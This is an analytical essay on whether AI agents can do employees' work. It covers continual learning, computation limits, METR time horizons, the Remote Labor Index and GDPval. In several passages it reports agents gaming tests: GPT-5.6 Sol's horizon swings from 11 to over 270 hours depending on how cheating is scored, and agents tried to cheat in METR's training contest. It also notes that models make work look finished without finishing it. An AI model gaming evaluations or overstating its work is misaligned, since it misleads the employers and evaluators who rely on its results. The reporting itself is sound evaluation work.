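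*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues instead that context and memory can replace changes to the model "for most practical purposes". This is plausible for the invoice clerk, since much of what she learns in her first year could be written in a file, such as which supplier accepts instalments, who approves what, and which contract has an unusual service tier. It's less plausible for Patel's video editors, who learned what his audience likes by noticing many small things that they might struggle to write down.

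Further training changes the model itself. A law firm could have a supplier train a model on legal work and keep the trained model. Training it every evening on that day's work is much harder, because new training often damages old abilities (catastrophic forgetting) and one day's work contains too little data to teach the model much. Patel adds that his editors learned their work without anyone having to build a separate training exercise for every part of it.

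The laboratories do build such exercises, including ones for browsers and spreadsheets. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel sees this as a bad sign for short timelines. He argues that the exercises are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that artificial general intelligence is not imminent if they won't. But the exercises can be worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job. A laboratory that expects this in three years can still make money from spreadsheet skills in the meantime, and it has to train those skills only once for all its customers.

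People in the field disagree about how long the problem will last. Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, sided with Patel, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The agent products with memory now on sale look closer to what Patel expected. He thought laboratories would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years.

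That would mean 2031 to 2036. In June 2025 Patel had given even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032, so his forecast hardly changed in those six months. He thinks agents fall short for now, but expects them to become far more valuable once they learn on the job, because each copy could then use what all the others had learned.

### A fixed amount of computation

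*Hallucination Stations* (2025), by Vishal Sikka of the AI company Vianai Systems and Varin Sikka of Stanford, offers something closer to a proof that language models cannot do some tasks reliably. Its argument starts from the fact that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for a prompt of a given length, however hard the question. One small Llama model, for example, performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the task was to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. Some tasks need more operations than the model performs, so it must get them wrong or be right by accident.

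They estimate the amount of computation at about *N*²·*d*, where *N* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of size *n* (smaller than *N*) that takes *n*³ steps or more, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate".

They apply the same limit to checking. An agent would need to examine about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes (19!/2) to confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by comparing it with every alternative. If agents can't check each other's work on hard tasks, they can't repair nine errors in ten on those tasks, and compounding errors become a serious problem again.

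The amount of computation is fixed, but the formula understates it. With 17 tokens, *N*²·*d* equals 109 billion only if *d* is about 378 million, but this model's *d* is about 3,000, so most of the operations come from other parts of the model. The theorem also has a gap. Ignoring constant factors, *n*³ can exceed *N*²·*d* only when *n* is larger than *d*, so a short task that takes *n*³ steps may be well within the model's capacity.

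A model does more computation with each token it produces, and an agent may call it hundreds of times. Sikka and Sikka reply that each step is still limited, and that models cannot produce nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. The second point is true of tasks where the number of steps grows exponentially, such as the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, but few tasks in an accounts department grow like that.

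The better reply is that agents can use tools. An agent that has to multiply two large matrices can write a program of about ten lines and run it, so that an ordinary computer does the *n*³ steps. The theorem assumes that the language model does all the work itself, which is like judging a clerk by whether she can do the year's accounts in her head. Sikka and Sikka concede that several models together can "obviously" do more than one, and they mention systems that combine models with more rigorous software, citing Vianai as one example.

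Tools do not make every task possible. No computer can find the shortest route through a large enough number of cities by trying every route. Human planners can't either and settle for a good route, so this limit does not separate agents from employees. An agent also has to recognise when it needs a program and write the correct one, and the theorem cannot establish how often it will make mistakes in doing so.

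An earlier proof that Sikka and Sikka cite, *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), has a similar gap. It does not cover mistakes on problems within a model's computational reach, and it offers little insight into how likely mistakes are. A manager needs to know how often an agent will be wrong on ordinary work. An impossibility proof alone need not worry her, for the reason summarised in the title of another paper, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

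### The products of 2025, and Karpathy's change of mind

Cal Newport bases his argument on products more than theory. The industry expected the skill of coding agents to carry over to other work. Newport suggests that it did not, citing the fourteen minutes ChatGPT agent spent on a drop-down menu. He concludes that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that the companies promised.

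This is a reasonable description of January 2026, but it leaves open whether anyone will find out how. Newport quotes Marcus's view that language models can never do it, and is wrong to write that Karpathy "implicitly agreed". Karpathy told Patel that an agent should be like an employee or intern, that nobody could use one that way because "they just don't work", and that fixing this would take about a decade. He also called the problems "tractable", the opposite of Marcus's view of language models.

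Using software through a screen might be harder for an agent than writing code. Patel points out that the internet supplied a huge amount of text to train on but no comparable record of people using computers. Screens also take more computation to process than text, and an agent may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken nevertheless expected that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an agent to do their taxes and leave it to collect the receipts, chase the invoices and file the form. Patel gave even odds that an agent could do this for his small business by 2028.

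Karpathy had worked on this problem years earlier in OpenAI's Universe project, where he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and was rewarded too rarely to learn anything. He now thinks the project came far too early, because the agent needed a language model first. Software has since learned to use websites, so Universe's failure did not show that the task was impossible. But the episode may partly support Marcus, because more practice with the same design would not have been enough and the solution was a new component.

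Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents soon after the interview. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, but by December agents were writing about 80% of it. In February he concluded that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agent built him a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months before, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026). By March, he said in Mint's *OpenAI co-founder says he is in a ‘state of psychosis’*, he had not typed a line of code since December, and another agent was running the lights, heating and pool at his home.

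The Decoder calls this a complete reversal, which is too strong. In October he was already using Claude and Codex every day and found them "extremely impressive". He said "they just don't work" to explain why Patel didn't give them his employees' work. His complaints in January also concern qualities an employer looks for. He said models don't ask for clarification, point out inconsistencies or push back when they should, and he advised people with important code to "watch them like a hawk". His view has changed a lot on programming, where he can read the code himself. His use of a home agent shows some change beyond programming, though a light that comes on at the wrong time does very little harm.

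In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic, where he is helping to start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Anything he has written about agents since then comes from an employee of a company that sells them. His change of mind is better evidence because it came months before he joined. But he is only one programmer, and a much more skilled one than most of the people who would have to supervise agents.

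Newport has changed his position less. In *Who Asked For This?*, he mocks the claim that AI is both shrinking and expanding the job market for new graduates. In January 2026 he asked people to stop reacting to predictions and respond to what AI can do now. That is good advice, and it also applies to the drop-down menu example, which is evidence about a 2025 product.

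## Time horizons: measuring agents by the length of task they can finish

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks how fast agents are improving by measuring their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's forecast of week-long tasks and the AI Futures Project's timelines are both based on time horizons. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon might need only two or three hours for a task that takes a person 12.

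### How METR turns test results into hours

The current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. One METR task, which Marcus describes in *The latest AI scaling graph*, resembles the invoice example. The agent has to write software that matches payments made in different time zones and currencies without processing any of them twice. Human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

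METR first times people doing the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality tests. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

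Next, METR chooses a harness, tries it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Software scores the results, and reviewers look at runs that may have involved cheating.

The last step, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the probability of success from the logarithm of human time. Using the logarithm means that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The curve can be written as

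*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*, and the 80% horizon is the length at which *p* equals 0.8.

### An older result, worked through

Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025 and now well behind the newest models, illustrates how success rates fall as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. If the odds of success (successes divided by failures) on a task lasting *t* minutes are (289/*t*)ᵏ, an 80% success rate at 27 minutes means odds of 4, so *k* is about 0.58. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds by about a third. The same curve implies about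 43% success on an eight-hour task and 22% on a forty-hour one.

The agent's success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff at the 50% horizon. On this curve, Opus 4.5 fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but still completes about a fifth of tasks that take a person a forty-hour working week. The forty-hour figure is an extrapolation, since METR had few tasks near that length.

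The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. This is the compounding-errors argument with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length *t*, as *p*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore always about a third of the 50% horizon (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32). For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes.

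| Time a person needs | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

Ord's model fits this result badly, because the 80% horizon was about 9% of the 50% horizon. One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. For example, METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a test mixes easy and hard tasks, average success falls more slowly with task length than Ord's model predicts, even if each task follows the model.

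Many of GPT-5's failures were not random, so a manager could learn which tasks it always completes and delegate those, provided that new tasks resemble earlier ones. If the failures had been pure chance, she would have had to check everything it did.

### The trend and its disputed speed

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This supports the argument that agents can keep errors from compounding by correcting them.

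The doubling time depends a good deal on the starting year and on the set of tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old results for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The time horizon grows less than fourfold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, but about seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project use a doubling time of roughly four months, close to the middle estimate.

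Much of the difference between the columns comes from the tasks, though the two sets of models also differ slightly. When METR retested models on the new tasks, its estimates fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4 but rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for recent models make the trend line steeper. METR considers the new task set an improvement but acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

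Estimates of how long people take to finish tasks are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because the times of people who succeed understate the difficulty of tasks that others fail.

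The growth rate is more robust. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that affects only the long tasks would change it. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test, the times for those tasks would be too short and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

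Forecasts vary widely depending on the doubling time used. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours. From that starting point, the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in late 2027 with the 89-day doubling time, in autumn 2028 with 131 days, and in early 2030 with 196 days.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

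METR estimated in January that the 50% horizon had risen from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about three and a half hours for GPT-5. It added Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the estimate for that model is about 12 hours after a March correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

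To fit the curve, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6's confidence interval was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. David Rein of METR urged people to take the warnings about noise in the result seriously. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally either, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she thought that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too conservative.

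Cheating makes the problem worse. An agent cheats when it gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider the figures robust. The gap is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Few tasks are long enough to challenge such a model, so the scoring of a handful can move the point where the curve reaches 50%.

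For an employer, 11 hours is the better figure, because a fake result is worse than an obvious failure if somebody acts on it. That figure could understate the model's ability, though, since the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if the shortcut had not been available.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's next update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update, published on 20 November, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Others have estimated current horizons indirectly. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's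 own index of model capability to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. His estimate is an extrapolation and does not come from testing those models on tasks of that length.

### From long software tasks to an employee

METR rejects the idea that this trend will soon produce agents that can replace employees, and explains on its website why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The argument it rejects is that if agents can do tasks that take a person a day or two, and the length doubles every few months, they will soon do tasks that take a month and then a year. Few office assignments are longer than that, so little would seem to be left for the employee.

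The 50% success threshold is an obvious weakness. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. He adds that models still have plenty of room to improve at the 80% threshold on METR's existing tasks. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours supports this second point.

However, requiring a higher success rate may only push the forecast back. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. For Opus 4.5, the gap between them was about 3.4 doublings, or 14 months if horizons double every four months. METR expects similar growth at higher reliability levels but, as Marcus complains, has no good measurements there. Its curve would give Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that number is unreliable because METR would need many more very short tasks to check it.

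High reliability matters even for short tasks, because much office work takes a long time only because it repeats them. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that rule, checking forty invoices at ten minutes each is a ten-minute task done forty times, rather than one task of nearly seven hours. If invoices were like METR's software tasks, Opus 4.5 would have about an 88% chance of checking each one correctly and would get about five of the forty wrong.

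They differ a lot from METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and clear criteria for success. The specification for the payment-matching program is 3,000 words long, while the finance manager's request was a single sentence. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He cites METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: software can score all of them, none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. The rarity of severe consequences helps agents a lot, because their success on long tasks depends on repairing mistakes.

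Witkin's conclusion goes too far. An agent that can do the equivalent of a working day's debugging on a complex program can do something that programmers are paid for. But METR's results support his objection to the tasks. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and later work found that their performance dropped substantially when they were scored on the whole result instead of by an algorithm.

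The people in the comparison also differ from established employees because they see each task for the first time. METR likens them to new hires or freelance contractors. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an estimate that someone who already knows the project might need perhaps a tenth as much time. A 12-hour horizon could then correspond to little more than an hour of an experienced colleague's work. In Naam's own comparison with real research work, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

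Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis question whether human time is a good measure of difficulty. A task that is quick for a person can be hard for a model, and Marcus gives the example of watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, human time does not predict how difficult a project is for agents. METR's curve shows that human time is a useful guide within software, but not that it works across a whole job.

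The best defence of the inference is that other kinds of work may be further behind on the same path. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, although it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. With a doubling every four months, a field where horizons are a hundred times shorter would be only about 27 months behind. That estimate holds only if progress there is as fast as in software. MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America, doubts this because it attributes the gains in coding and maths to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The method works in those fields because software can check the answers, and it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

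In July 2026 METR tested agents on more open-ended research, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It compared what agents and people would have to spend to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, which would have taken a person roughly 24 hours. But agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. Agents also tried to cheat several times. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. The test was hard because people had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and it did not include the newest models.

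The contest still used a clock to test whether an idea worked, but the November update included tasks whose results people had to judge. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR nevertheless rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff's opinion unless the bar was lower than usefulness to METR's own researchers. Even so, models improved on this kind of work within a year, which counts against the view that progress stops on tasks that can't be checked automatically. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them.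 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

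## Tests on commissioned work with a complete brief

METR scores most of its tasks with software, which restricts it to work that software can score. In two other tests, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, people compare an agent's work with a professional's work on the same assignment. The agent is given everything it needs to do the assignment. The results look contradictory. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% against experienced professionals on GDPval, which is OpenAI's own test, but it matched the professional on 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

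The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work, with its brief and input files. After discarding some of these samples and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 29 hours and about $630. Scale AI chose freelance work because it comes in self-contained pieces with a clear brief and a price.

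### A flat and a ring

One of the ten publicly available projects is the redesign of a flat. The client supplied a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The client asked for six furniture layouts and three bathroom designs, each bathroom design with a 3D model and at least three rendered views. For the chosen layout, the client also wanted plans for lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and toilet installation. The register's measurements are metric, but the furniture plans had to be in feet and inches. The freelancer reported 22 hours of work, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

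The agent receives the same brief and files, is told not to ask questions, and returns a folder of work. Three people compare it with the freelancer's, and each decides whether a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, accept it as equal, or consider it better. The majority verdict counts, and the automation rate is the share of projects where that verdict is equal or better. Judges may stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable, but they must overlook small omissions that the freelancer also made. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

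In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* showed three newer models' work on the flat. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without textures. A client who approved the picture would have had no usable design to build from. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 produced more accurate plans and more detailed models. Fable 5's were the best of the three, but the Center still thought no client would accept them as finished work.

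It reached the same verdict on Fable 5's engagement ring. The client wanted the emerald-cut stone replaced with a marquise, a pointed oval. The ring looked far better than earlier attempts, but a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were rounded and carelessly made.

These failures are less serious than those of 2025. In the first round, judges found poor quality in 46% of deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupt or unusable files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%; some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

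The judges agreed with each other 94% of the time in 2025, but two judges who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues provided better evidence of the judges' accuracy by auditing every accepted deliverable and reviewing rejections on 50 random projects, where they found no mistaken rejections. But most faults were obvious at the time, and the researchers expected the judges to agree less often as the agents' work improved.

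### The rise to 15.8%

The best automation rate rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. The rates below come from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 | Harness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 | Manus's own |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 | The test makers' own, upgraded |
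| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 | Codex with a critic, $50 a project |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 | Claude Code with a critic, $50 a project |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about 38 | Claude Code with a critic, $150 a project |

The first reports of Fable 5's score, including one in Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2026) on 6 July, gave it as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that judges had assessed only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. That means Fable 5 succeeded on 35 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still far above Opus 4.8's. The Center has since given the score as 15.8%.

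Chance matters more than this correction. The leaderboard has no confidence intervals, but if the projects are treated as a random sample, 38 successes in 240 give a rough 95% interval of 12% to 21%. The original 2.5% came from six successes, and the next two agents had five each, which is too few to rank the agents of 2025.

The series as published in July ends with Fable 5 and has no figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the other models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. If those models continued the trend, 15.8% understates what agents could do by the end of 2026. In November, Epoch AI's page on the test, *Remote Labor Index*, still put current scores in the low single digits.

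Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, measured by the time the freelancer had taken, so the Center decided against calculating time horizons. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but failed at work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game. Even in 2025, Manus's six successes were worth $287 each on average, more than the median project. With so few successes, a modest effect of length could go undetected, but a decline as steep as the one METR found in software would probably have shown up. A freelance agency would therefore have to learn which kinds of work agents do well, because the size of a job is not a safe guide to whether an agent can do it.

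### How much of the rise comes from the harness

The agents tested in July also worked under better conditions. In 2025 an agent in the test makers' desktop environment had one hour by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34 to generate, so the $30 limit hardly mattered. In July an agent had up to 24 hours, over thirty professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor if the project needed one. It could spend $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

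The Center also added what it calls a worker-critic loop. One agent does the work, and another opens the files, takes screenshots and criticises the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out. The Center introduced the loop because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that results improved but doesn't say by how much.

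The published results don't include the same model in both set-ups, a comparison that would help separate the two causes. In 2025 GPT-5 completed about four projects in a harness based on typed commands and two in one where it used a desktop with mouse and keyboard. This suggests that harnesses matter, though the difference is only two projects. But the test makers told Brand and Burnham that Opus 4.5 already had a longer time limit and more software, and it still completed only about 4% of projects, which suggests that the set-up matters less.

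The cleanest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which ran in the same harness with the same kind of critic. Fable 5 scored 7.5 points higher, which is more than half of the total rise of 13.3 points. Most of that difference must come from the model, unless the larger budget contributed a lot. A pessimistic estimate assumes that the new harness caused the whole doubling from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and that it doubles any model's score. Fable 5 would then have scored about 8% without it, and the harness would account for about three fifths of the total rise. The true share is probably smaller, since Opus 4.8 is a better model than Opus 4.6. It could be larger only if strong models gain more from a critic than weak ones do.

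An employer who buys an agent gets the model and the harness together and needn't care which one did the work. The difference matters for a forecast, because raising a test's time limit from one hour to 24 can improve scores only once.

The critic has a weakness, which the Center discovered when it tried to replace its human judges. It built an automated judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. On four earlier models, the Center adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate matched the human rate of 3.3%. Then it tried the judge on two models that had played no part in the adjustment:

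| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge overstated success by a factor of 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. According to the Center, this happened because judging requires skilled use of professional software, which is what agents are worst at. A judge has to open the 3D project and look at the geometry to notice that GPT-5.5's bathroom was a fake. Either the harness's critic, which is also an AI agent, missed the fake, or the money ran out before the worker had repaired it. Newer models seem to have improved faster at making work look finished than at finishing it. A firm that uses one agent to approve another's work should expect some of the same overstatement.

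### GDPval: blind comparison across 44 occupations

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) introduced GDPval, named after gross domestic product, in September 2025, a month before the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they considered the occupations where at least 60% of the tasks, weighted by importance, are digital, and picked those with the largest total pay, for 44 occupations in all. Professionals averaging 14 years of experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable by a professional. An average task takes about seven hours.

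OpenAI used 220 of these tasks for the main results. Experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled deliverables, taking over an hour on average per comparison. A model's score is usually the share of comparisons that its work won or tied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%, which is some evidence that the test was fair, since a competitor ran it. The strongest models were close to parity with humans in government, retail and wholesale work.

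Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December, as Arora reported in *GDPVAL* (2025). In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reported a top score of 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Hindsight may account for some of the increase, because about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed, and agents with web access can look up what happened. One such task asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025.

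OpenAI has since moved on to a harder version. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), its internal GDPval v2 draws on projects in consulting, finance and design to test longer assignments. In November OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol improved on its own predecessor by 5.3. Without absolute scores, these gains show that the models are still improving on such work but not whether they match a consultant. (GDPval-AA v2 is a different test. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes it as a version by the company Artificial Analysis, which ranks models against one another on the 220 public tasks.)

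A win rate can be turned into an estimate of uplift. Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. Her expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time for the review, *w* the win rate and *H* the time she would need without the model. On the 220 tasks *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109. GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as the professional. With its win rate of 39%, the expected total is about 360 minutes, and she works only 1.12 times as fast as before. Reviewing and redoing the work consumes almost the whole gain.

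If the win rate were 74% and the times stayed the same, she would work about 1.85 times as fast, and reviewing would take half of the time she still spent on the task. The formula leaves out the damage from a serious mistake that she overlooks, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that repairing a bad draft would take her at least as long as starting again.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% and 1.7%

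The same model took both tests within a few months, so most of the gap must come from the tests and the harnesses. The tests differ most in the kind of work they set. Mazeika and colleagues left out Upwork's writing categories because models could already do many such projects. They also needed deliverables that a judge could inspect in a web browser. The remaining projects are mostly video, 3D models, graphic design, audio and architecture. GDPval's tasks are mostly research and writing, and usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The index doesn't cover bookkeeping either, so its 15.8% is poor evidence about whether agents can do the work of a clerk who reconciles invoices. GDPval's spreadsheet tasks are closer to that work.

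The software is also different. A language model can produce a report or a spreadsheet by writing code, which it does well. For a 3D model or an animation, it has to operate a graphical program and check whether the result looks right. The harnesses made this harder. Brand and Burnham note that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that the agents used, so the agents had to use free alternatives. In another early harness, agents relied on a separate video model, so their work contained its mistakes, such as garbled lettering.

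Judges on the two tests also answered different questions. GDPval's experts say which of two deliverables they prefer, even if neither is good enough to use. *Remote Labor Index* judges decide whether a client would accept the work, and one fatal flaw is enough for a rejection. They also know which deliverable is the agent's, and their training covers the usual faults of AI work. GDPval's graders aren't told which deliverable is the model's, though its style can give it away.

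Graders can prefer a deliverable despite its faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons for slides and 45% for spreadsheets, but did much worse on plain text. The outlet suspects that graders rewarded neat layout. OpenAI found Claude strongest on appearance and GPT-5 strongest on accuracy, which gives this some support. However, plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, so layout may not fully explain the gap.

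The comparison can also be unfair to the agent, because work that loses may still be usable. When OpenAI asked other experts to rate GPT-5's losing deliverables, the most common verdict was that they were acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the losing deliverables were bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, for example a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, so no more than about 18% of its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use. A manager who needed only acceptable work could have used far more of it than the 39% that won. Using it unread would still be unsafe, because she wouldn't know which deliverables contained catastrophic errors.

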